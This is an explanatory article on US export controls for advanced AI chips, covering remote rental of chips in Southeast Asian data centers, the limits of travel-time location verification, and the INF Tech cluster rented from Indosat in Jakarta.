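# Renting Export-Controlled AI Chips Abroad, and Why Tracking the Chips Does Not Reveal the User

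## Why renting a chip was not an export

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, B200 and GB300. Chinese companies have nonetheless used chips they are not allowed to buy by renting them over the internet in data centers in Indonesia, Japan, Australia, Malaysia and Thailand. The chips stay where the seller shipped them, and only data travels between them and the customer. Until November 2026 US export law generally did not restrict such rentals, because in 2009 the responsible agency decided that supplying computing power is different from exporting a computer.

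That agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. It applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technical know-how with both civilian and military uses.

### Which chips the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts controlled goods into numbered classes. Advanced AI chips fall into class 3A090, and the computers that contain them into class 4A090. BIS's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, split the chip class into group ".a" for the most capable chips and group ".b" for weaker ones.

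The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines in a technical note to class 3A090, according to the law firm Pillsbury. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length adjusts for the fact that chips run faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H200, for instance, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It performs about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs.

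In January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began reviewing applications to sell chips to users in China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and fall below a limit on memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The chips that matter most for training leading models are too powerful to qualify: Nvidia's Blackwell line (which includes the B200 and GB300), its newer Rubin processors and AMD's MI350X.

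### From the chipmaker to the tenant

Four other companies can come between the company that designs a chip and the company whose work runs on it. One firm often fills two of these roles. A large cloud provider, for example, is usually both owner and operator.

| Party | What it does | What it ordinarily knows about the next party |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Designs the chip and has a foundry make it | Which server builders and distributors buy; often the final buyer of a large order |
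| Server builder | Assembles chips, memory and networking into servers | The buyer's name and the delivery address |
| Owner | Buys the servers and carries them on its books | The operator, through a hosting or management contract |
| Operator | Runs the data center or the servers in it | Whoever signed the rental contract and pays the bills |
| Intermediary | Rents capacity and resells it | Its own customer, whom the operator may never deal with |
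| Tenant | Runs its work on the chips | Its own staff and users |

A chipmaker may know that a thousand servers went to a company in Jakarta but not whether that company's customer is a local bank or a reseller acting for a firm in Shanghai. That information is in contracts that the chipmaker did not sign and has no automatic right to read. The operator knows more because it deals with the paying customer and can monitor its own network and power use, but it does not normally see what program the customer is running. If the customer is an intermediary, the operator does not know even the end user's name unless it asks.

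### What counts as an export

The EAR govern the movement of items. The definition of an export in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.13 Export* begins with "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a reexport as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The rules also cover many chips that never enter the United States, such as a Taiwanese-made Nvidia chip on its way to Malaysia, because BIS claims authority over certain foreign-made products of US technology.

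In one case, an export can happen without anything crossing a border. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But this rule covers the release of knowledge, and letting a foreigner run calculations on a machine does not reveal how its chip is designed or made.

Chip licensing long depended mainly on where an item was going. In November 2023, BIS also began to take account of who was behind the buyer. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, wherever the company takes delivery. Group D:5 is the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries, and it includes China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong. A Chinese firm therefore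 cannot avoid the requirement by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

Two policy changes then put the requirement in doubt. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and moved the headquarters test for the strongest chips into it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, which left exporters unsure whether the older test still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that it did, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The agency reasoned that the test predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered it.

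The number of chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime is unknown. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that such sales may have gone on for almost a year, but according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. The officials' position has formal support, since BIS described the requirement as continuing. Yet BIS also told bona fide data center operators that, "until further notice", they need not stop using their chips because of the memo. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, reads that passage as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid licence. The assurance suggests that BIS was not sure all the chips had been licensed.

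### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

The headquarters test concerns who receives a chip. A tenant does not receive the chip, and BIS had decided that renting was therefore not an export long before anyone rented chips to train large AI models.

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, then fairly new services that let customers store data or run programs on other people's machines. BIS answered in an advisory opinion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009) that supplying computational capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sends the customer controlled software, or a manual or technical advice that is not public, only that software, manual or advice is an export.

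The provider therefore need not ask about a customer's nationality. If the customer takes the resulting data home, that alone does not make the provider the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. For a customer training an AI model, the result is the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled certain weights, but BIS never enforced it and has since deleted that part.

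BIS did keep some limits. A US person needs a licence for any service, including computing, that the person knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by ignoring strong signs of such use. In 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS warned that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence or weapons uses in China and so require a licence. That warning depends on what the provider knows about the end use, and it did not make ordinary commercial renting an export.

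In November 2014 BIS applied the same reasoning to online stores whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the agency said that the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing at the time, counted this as the third opinion in a series on cloud services, so providers had good reason by then to consider the matter settled.

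When BIS issued its 2009 opinion, the regulations already barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using computers exported under a particular licence exception, even over a network. BIS held that this restriction on computational access did not apply to cloud services where the work moves among many machines and nobody can tell which user is on which one. This part of the opinion has aged less well, because it does not describe a tenant who rents a whole cluster for years and whose machines the operator could identify. The main holding rested on the fact that nothing goes to the user, which is as true of a private cluster as of a shared one. BIS did add the usual caution that different facts might lead to different obligations.

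### The same server, bought and rented

Suppose that in early 2026 a company in Shanghai wants a server with eight B200 chips for use in Jakarta. If it orders one, the seller needs a licence because the buyer is headquartered in China. The seller also needs a licence if an Indonesian subsidiary places the order, because the ultimate parent is still in Shanghai. The application would probably fail, since BIS reviews such requests with a presumption of denial. BIS kept that presumption in January 2026 for Chinese-owned firms outside China, even as it relaxed its policy on H200-class chips for users inside China.

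Now suppose that an Indonesian company with no Chinese parent orders the same server for itself. The seller needed no licence then, because BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement and exports to Indonesia had not needed a licence before. The company installs the server in Jakarta and rents all of it to the firm in Shanghai, which sends its data over the network and collects the results. Under the 2009 opinion, the rental was not an export, and the operator had no duty under the EAR to ask where its customer came from. The Shanghai firm could have rented a thousand such servers under the same rules. BIS began requiring licences for chips in data centers that serve such firms at scale on 19 November 2026, under section 744.24 of the EAR.

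Buying a server gives more control than renting one. An owner can move it, resell it or take it apart, and keeps it if relations deteriorate, while the operator of a rented server can quickly cut off the tenant's access. For training a model, though, the tenant gets nearly everything an owner would.

### Smuggling, subsidiaries and remote access

Public discussion often runs together three ways in which a Chinese firm can get the use of restricted chips.

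Smuggling, or physical diversion, means moving chips to a country or buyer that the licence or rule does not allow. In the example, someone would truck the server out of the Jakarta data center and fly it to Shenzhen. This was illegal throughout, and it leaves the server missing from the data center.

When a Chinese company buys the server through a foreign subsidiary, the server stays in Jakarta but the subsidiary owns it. According to BIS, the seller has needed a licence for such a sale since November 2023. An inspector who finds the server in its rack can't tell whether the sale was lawful without the buyer's ownership records.

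With remote access, the server is in Jakarta and its owner really is Indonesian. The only Chinese party is the tenant, and the rental contract may name an intermediary instead. Before November 2026, this arrangement was generally lawful.

In practice, renting and buying can overlap. An operator that appears independent may have a Chinese parent, in which case the apparent rental conceals a purchase. Officials also blur the two. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". He treated this conduct as a breach of export rules. Acquiring the servers without a licence would have been a breach, but merely accessing someone else's was not obviously one.

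### Why "diversion" is a disputed word

People who call remote access a form of diversion base this on the purpose of the controls. Washington wants to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power that leading AI models require, and a rented cluster provides it. BIS took this view when it announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describing the rule as a way to stop firms from circumventing existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

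"Diversion" is a poor description of lawful rental under the earlier law, because diversion means that an item ends up somewhere it may not go, and a rented chip does not move. BIS also treated the two problems separately in its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It addressed remote access through a control on data centers, and diversion through a separate licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It called the data center control a "logical extension of existing controls", which implies that the existing controls did not already cover remote access. The law firm Wiley likewise concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US controls had not barred data centers from giving such access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote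 Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS express power over remote access.

The question is not fully settled, however. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) warns clients that BIS also made "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese tenants. The headquarters test covers chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent. If an operator buys a cluster to order for one Chinese tenant, and the exporter knows it, one could argue, for example, that the chips were for the tenant all along. The 2009 opinion does not settle that point, because it concerned the service an operator provides once it has the machines, not the shipment of the machines to the operator.

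## What a location check measures, and why it cannot see the tenant

Much of the US effort to enforce the chip controls has gone into locating chips. Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in or near the place where it should be. It can expose smuggling but not a Chinese tenant, because a rented chip is in the right place and the check does not identify who is renting it.

### How the check works

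Later proposals build on the design in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Brass and Aarne adapted a method from cloud storage researchers, who worried that a provider might breach its contract by moving customers' data to another country to save money.

Brass and Aarne considered satellite positioning and decided against relying on it. Data centers tend to block the signals, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. Internet addresses and nearby phone masts are also easy to falsify. Travel time is harder to fake, since no signal moves faster than light. A check that uses travel time has four steps:

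1. The manufacturer stores a secret key, different for every chip, in a protected part of the chip.
2. A server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back.
4. The landmark stops the clock, verifies the signature and calculates how far away the chip can be.

The signature shows which chip replied. The random number is new each time, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. The landmark times the reply, so nobody has to trust a clock inside the chip.

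If the round trip takes T milliseconds and signals travel at v kilometers per millisecond, the chip is at most v × T/2 kilometers away. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 km in a vacuum. Detours on the route and the time the chip needs to compute its signature only lengthen T, so the true distance is always smaller than this limit.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply from a server in Jakarta after 10 milliseconds. The chip is at most 1,000 km away if the signal travels at fiber speed, and at most 1,500 km away even if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and the Chinese mainland begins about 2,200 km away, so the chip is in neither. Jakarta is about 900 km from Singapore, so the round trip would take 9 milliseconds over a perfectly straight fiber. A real connection may well take longer, but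 even a reply within 13 milliseconds would rule out Hainan.

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one could come from near or far. Brass and Aarne show this with measured times to a landmark in Osaka. From Tokyo the signal took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which at fiber speed puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. From Shanghai it took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. A circle of that size contains all of Japan as well as Shanghai, so an inspector could not conclude that the chip was in China, only that it had not been shown to be elsewhere. Replies can also be slow because internet routes can be very indirect. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far.

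The assumed signal speed also matters. No equipment can send a signal faster than light in a vacuum, but using that speed in the calculation makes every circle 50% wider. The chip in Tokyo could then be up to 1,400 km from Osaka, a range that includes part of the Chinese coast, so its honest owner would fail the check. After some experiments with real network times, Brass and Aarne thought such failures might occur in more than half of cases.

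More landmarks close to the data centers would reduce the problem. Brass and Aarne expected a few dozen to be enough for the whole world. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. The total, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, is still small compared with the price of the chips.

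A smuggler who wants a chip to appear close gains nothing by delaying its reply. A stolen key would be more useful. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose recognizing each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and in small tests their method re-identified up to 100% of chips. If it works at scale, it will link replies to chips more reliably, but it will not show who is using the chips.

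### The same check with a different tenant

In the Jakarta example, the server's Indonesian owner first rents it to a local bank and, when that contract ends, to an AI company in Shanghai.

| Part of the check | Tenant is a bank in Jakarta | Tenant is an AI company in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Key that signs the reply | The chip's own | The chip's own |
| Landmark | Singapore | Singapore |
| Round-trip time | 10 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
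| Greatest possible distance | 1,500 km | 1,500 km |
| Site in the owner's records | Jakarta | Jakarta |
| Result | Pass | Pass |

The tenant's name, or an intermediary's, is in the rental contract, the invoices and the operator's list of accounts. The location check uses none of these, so a pass is equally likely whoever the tenant is. An inspector who thought before the check that one in five clusters in a region had Chinese tenants should still think so after every chip in the region has passed.

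A more precise location check would still not reveal who is using the chip. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document in favor of mandatory checks, gives about 50 miles. Brass and Aarne mention research with a typical error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful. Even if engineers reduced the error to a few feet, the check would identify only the rack that holds the chip.

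Critics of compulsory tracking argue that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes) in Singapore, which might be doing ordinary cloud work for an American firm, or might sit in a cluster that a China-linked middleman controls and uses to train models. The article also contends that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. That claim now looks weak, because CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) concludes that the government could introduce location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But even checks that worked perfectly would not show who was using the GPU in Singapore.

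Brass and Aarne describe their system as a way for chip owners to make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are, and in an ordinary rental the owner's claim is true. Brass and Aarne do not discuss remote tenants. The closest they come to discussing use is suggesting that location data could reveal large clusters, which might indicate that someone is training an AI model. The data would show a cluster in Jakarta, but would look the same whether the model belonged to an Indonesian company or a Chinese one.

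That omission is reasonable for a proposal about smuggling, particularly one from 2024, when renting a chip generally did not count as an export. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from controlling shipments to controlling the use of computing power. A tool for verifying shipments does not automatically work for verifying use.

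### Could the operator locate the user instead?

An operator can usually see the network address of whoever connects to a server, and the address gives a rough idea of the country. If a reseller manages the cluster for its clients, the operator sees the reseller's address. If the tenant has an office in Singapore, staff there may submit the work, and many international companies route their employees' traffic through regional offices anyway.

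None of this requires deception. An engineer in a Chinese company's Singapore office really is in Singapore, but the US rules depend on where the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. An address in Shanghai would give the operator good reason to ask questions, but the operator can learn very little from a Singapore address, because an innocent customer and a Chinese subsidiary could both have one.

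Timing the connection to the user, as a landmark times its connection to a chip, does not reliably locate the user. A chip has a secret key that ties its reply to one physical object, but a company has no such key. A fast reply from the user's end shows that some machine is nearby, but the people directing the work may be elsewhere. A slow reply proves little, as with a chip.

A distant user also doesn't need a fast connection. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange intermediate results constantly and quickly, but those exchanges take place inside the data center. The tenant only sends in a program and data, starts the job, checks its progress occasionally and collects the finished weights. Over a job that lasts weeks, an extra tenth of a second on each message to Shanghai makes no practical difference.

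Even moving the data takes only a small part of the total time. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) fills about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that in roughly 13 hours.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, the Chinese developers Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have relied mainly on remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. This suggests that distance is not a serious handicap for training.

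Operators could also measure the work the chips are doing. This is a different technique from locating a chip or a user, and operators would learn more from it about the type of job than about who the customer is.

### What location data is still good for

Location checks are still useful against companies that only pretend to rent out chips. A cloud business is good cover for smuggling because it has an ordinary reason to order thousands of servers. Suppose an operator in Malaysia buys 1,000 servers, installs 600 and sends the other 400 to China. Its records could look like any other cloud company's. Under a compulsory check, the chips in the 400 missing servers would reply too slowly or not at all, and the regulator would know something was wrong. The Singapore operator Megaspeed came under scrutiny partly because of suspicion that chips had been moved on in this way.

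The amount of smuggling makes location checks worth doing. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number could be very different. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that such estimates are based on the little more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, and that nobody knows how many remain hidden.

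Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on getting around them, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would prevent. The CSET team also compared the checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. The team still recommends inspections as a follow-up, since a missing or late reply is a lead that someone has to check in person.

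A register of chips would make the checks more useful. The version Brass and Aarne outline might list each chip's serial number, the company that bought it and where it is used. A successful check alone shows only that a chip is outside China, but a register would also let a regulator tell whether the chip is where its owner reported it. Cheating would be harder too, because a smuggler would need chips with registered sites close to their real location.

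For remote access, the register is useful because it identifies a building and a company. An inspector who knows that 4,000 B200 chips are at a certain site in Johor knows whom to ask for the rental contracts and payment records. But the register does not require the operator to hand them over, and the operator may never have learned who its customer's customer was, since it generally had no duty to ask before November 2026.

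A chip's entry is of little use if it still names the first buyer after the chip has been resold. CSET therefore recommends that a single body keep track of every chip's intended location and verify it, however many times the chip is sold. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

Location data can also help investigators choose between explanations. If a Chinese developer seems to have used chips it could not buy, and those chips are all at their registered sites abroad, rental becomes more likely and smuggling less likely. Strict location checks would presumably also shift some business from smuggling to renting, because they make smuggling riskier without making renting riskier.

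### Where location checks stand in late 2026

The Chip Security Act is the main proposal to make verification compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports.

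The main provision of the committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of "whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Under that wording, a rented chip in Jakarta would pass because the chip itself has not been illegally diverted.

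The mechanism does not have to use timing signals. Rehman notes that the department could choose on-site audits instead, but objects that the text calls only for "periodic" audits, which would let a cheater prepare for the visit. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version, also accepts certifications from companies with US headquarters that they can account for all their chips and still control and operate them. A US cloud company with a Chinese tenant could truthfully certify this, because the provider keeps control of the hardware in a rental.

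Supporters in the Senate want to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, carried a report that the Senate's version would include the Act. By November the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the defense package, according to a Politico report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Act was not yet law then.

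In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him otherwise in private technical talks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that, by Foster's account, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment, but Nvidia's own product suggests that the requirements are feasible.

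Nvidia announced that product in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring the health, temperature and power use of chips in data centers. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that customers would install it themselves and that it would estimate a chip's location from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to enable this first on its Blackwell chips, which have better security features for proving their identity. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that US calls for location checks had led China's top cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about backdoors in its chips. Nvidia denies that there are any.

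On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would make the software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. These are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, and they include many of the operators a Chinese tenant might use. Nvidia gave no start date. The software covers more than 100,000 data center chips so far, less than a quarter as many as smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Installing it was voluntary, so those chips probably belong to the owners least likely to be hiding anything.

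Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling and diversion that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. In the same announcement, Nvidia addresses remote access separately, saying it is applying the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide.

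## INF Tech in Jakarta: a startup at the end of a chain of sales

The earlier Jakarta example closely resembles a real deal. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai, had arranged to rent about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data center. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a server builder in California, which had resold them to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison (Indosat). Lawyers told the paper that the deal was legal, even though Aivres is partly owned by a Chinese group on a US trade blacklist.

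### How the deal came about

On 21 March 2024, days after Nvidia unveiled its Blackwell chips, Indosat announced that it was ready to add them to its infrastructure (Suparman 2024, *Indosat Leads with NVIDIA's GPU Computing*). In mid-2024 Aivres negotiated the sale of 32 GB200 server racks to Indosat for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304. That is about $3.1 million a rack, or $43,000 a chip, including the other processors and the networking in the rack. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* calls the cluster relatively small next to those of OpenAI and xAI, though its total processing performance is roughly 90 million.

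Indosat bought the racks only after it had signed a customer for them, INF Tech. According to the Journal's sources, Aivres brought in INF, which then negotiated with Indosat. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai took part in the talks, but INF alone signed the contract. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, a US citizen born in China, heads the university's AI institute.

The servers had reached Jakarta by October 2025. Tom's Hardware describes them as installed by then, but Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* (2025) reported in mid-November that installation was not yet complete. The Journal's subheading, reproduced in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), describes the chips as "ready to help" the Shanghai company. The reporting documents a rental contract and the delivery of hardware, but not any model that INF trained on it.

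The Wall Street Journal traced the servers to a building in Jakarta between a private school and an apartment complex, but some outlets that covered its investigation wrongly placed them in China. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...* describes the servers arriving on "Chinese shores", and Asia Times wrote that the Journal had found servers diverted into China.

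### What each seller knew, and what the law required

Nvidia knew Aivres well. Aivres has Nvidia's highest partner status, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), and co-sponsored one of Nvidia's big corporate events in 2025. The sale needed no export licence because both companies are in California and nothing left the country. Nvidia also worked directly with Indosat, including on an Indonesian AI center with Blackwell chips described in NVIDIA's *Indonesia on Track to Achieve Sovereign AI Goals*. Nvidia may well have known where the racks were going, but whether it knew about INF is not public. It told the Journal that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. This statement covers Aivres but does not address tenants such as INF, which was two contracts further down the chain.

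The export took place when Aivres shipped the racks to Indosat. Aivres knew the buyer, the destination and the tenant, since it had introduced the tenant. Sending such chips to Indonesia needed no licence unless the headquarters test applied to the buyer. Indosat's owners are Qatar's Ooredoo and Hong Kong's CK Hutchison, according to Zero Hedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole*. Because the test treats Hong Kong as part of China, the sale would have needed a licence if CK Hutchison had been the ultimate parent. The lawyers who called the deal legal presumably concluded that CK Hutchison was not the ultimate parent.

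The AI Diffusion Rule, which was not enforced, would have tightened control over sales to Indonesia. Tom's Hardware writes that the rule would have prevented the deal. Thea Kendler, who was responsible for export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, told the Journal, more modestly, that it would have given the government a chance to examine the customer as well as the exporter. Her claim is easier to defend, because the government might have examined INF and approved the sale.

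Indosat knew INF by name and had met people from Fudan. Under BIS's 2009 opinion the rental was not an export, so Indosat needed no licence to give INF access. INF, Fudan and Indosat were all absent from the Entity List, the US list of organizations that sellers need a licence to supply. The lawyers' one condition was that INF must not use the chips for work on military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

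The argument that the deal was legal is weakest at the export to Indosat. Aivres found the Chinese tenant before Indosat placed its order, so one could argue that the chips were "for" INF from the start and that the headquarters test applied. But Indosat paid for the racks, owns and runs them, and can rent them to somebody else when INF leaves. The lawyers' reading fits those facts better, but a cluster bought with one Chinese tenant in mind is a harder case than a general cloud service that happens to have Chinese customers.

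### Aivres and Inspur

The blacklisted group is Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List in March 2023, and US officials have accused it of helping build supercomputers for the Chinese military. Sellers can apply for a licence to supply a listed company, but the government is likely to refuse, according to Fidelity's *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*.

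Inspur renamed its California business, Inspur Systems, to Aivres after the listing but kept the same offices and staff, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*. Asia Times found in company filings that Inspur's Shenzhen-listed arm still described Aivres as its wholly owned US distribution unit in August 2023. The arm's next annual report, published in April 2024, no longer mentioned Aivres or any US operations. Aivres began negotiating with Indosat a few months later.

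Accounts of who owns Aivres now do not agree:

- The Journal reported in 2025 that Inspur owned one third of Aivres's parent company. Asia Times gives this as a 33% stake in Aivres itself.
- Asia Times, in its article on the New York Times investigation, calls Aivres Inspur's US subsidiary.
- CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that two of Nvidia's California customers are Chinese-owned. Kommersant names Aivres as one of them.
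- Some Chinese commentators say that the state-owned China Greatwall Technology Group now controls Aivres completely, but they cite no official announcement.

Aivres does not publish its ownership structure, so outsiders cannot easily settle the matter.

Even a wholly Chinese-owned Aivres could apparently have bought the racks from Nvidia and shipped them to an independent Indonesian company. The Entity List applied to the organizations named on it, and BIS never named Aivres. Of the six Inspur subsidiaries it added in March 2025, five were in China and one was in Taiwan. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones, but Aivres is American and the stake in it was only one-third. BIS also suspended that rule for a year in November 2025. The headquarters test did not block the sale either, because Aivres received its chips in California and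 was itself the exporter.

The $100 million Jakarta deal was a small part of Aivres's business. The New York Times found in September 2026 that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, so INF's cluster was less than 2% of the total. More than $3 billion of the exports were computers with Blackwell chips, and Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers. John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, responded that Nvidia does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners who help it comply with the export rules.

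### The planned work and the concern about military use

People briefed on INF's plans told the Journal that the company would train models for financial analysis and for scientific research such as drug discovery. INF said that it does no research with military applications and that it complies with US export controls. None of the coverage cites evidence to the contrary.

Critics worry about how the cluster could be used later. China's policy of civil-military fusion encourages the armed forces to draw on civilian technology, and Beijing can compel private companies to cooperate with the state. A cluster rented for drug discovery can run other programs the next day. But these concerns apply to every Chinese tenant, whatever its record, so they support a general rule better than they support singling out INF. They also make the lawyers' condition hard to check, since Indosat would probably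 have to rely on INF's word about what its programs do.

Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, told the Journal that American and Chinese customers face the same regulation. "If it clears all the regulations, we support it," he said. He added that the project will support AI tools for Indonesia and Southeast Asia and that INF never gets physical access to the chips. The lack of physical access makes theft less likely, but it does not limit what INF can compute. Nvidia described its partner checks, praised the Trump administration's policy, and said the Biden-era controls had helped foreign rivals. Aivres did not respond.

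INF hoped to repeat the arrangement with data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to people familiar with its plans.

### Indosat's chip business since then

Renting out chips brought in $33 million for Indosat in the first half of 2026, more than the $28 million it brought in during all of 2025, according to Hancock (2026), in *Qatar's Ooredoo, Nvidia, and Nokia unveil multi-billion-dollar AI compute platform*. Customers have signed contracts worth another $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion over the coming years. Indosat expected to have about 28 megawatts of chip capacity by the third quarter of 2026. A GB200 rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so the 32 racks bought for INF would account for about 4 megawatts of that.

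In August 2026 Ooredoo announced a much larger venture in Indonesia called Zankore, backed by Nvidia, Nokia and Indosat. Ooredoo holds 49% and is initially committing $800 million over five years. Zankore plans to start with about 200 megawatts in the first half of 2027, roughly fifty times the power of INF's racks. It aims to have contracts for 1 gigawatt within three years and forecasts revenue of about $13 billion over five years.

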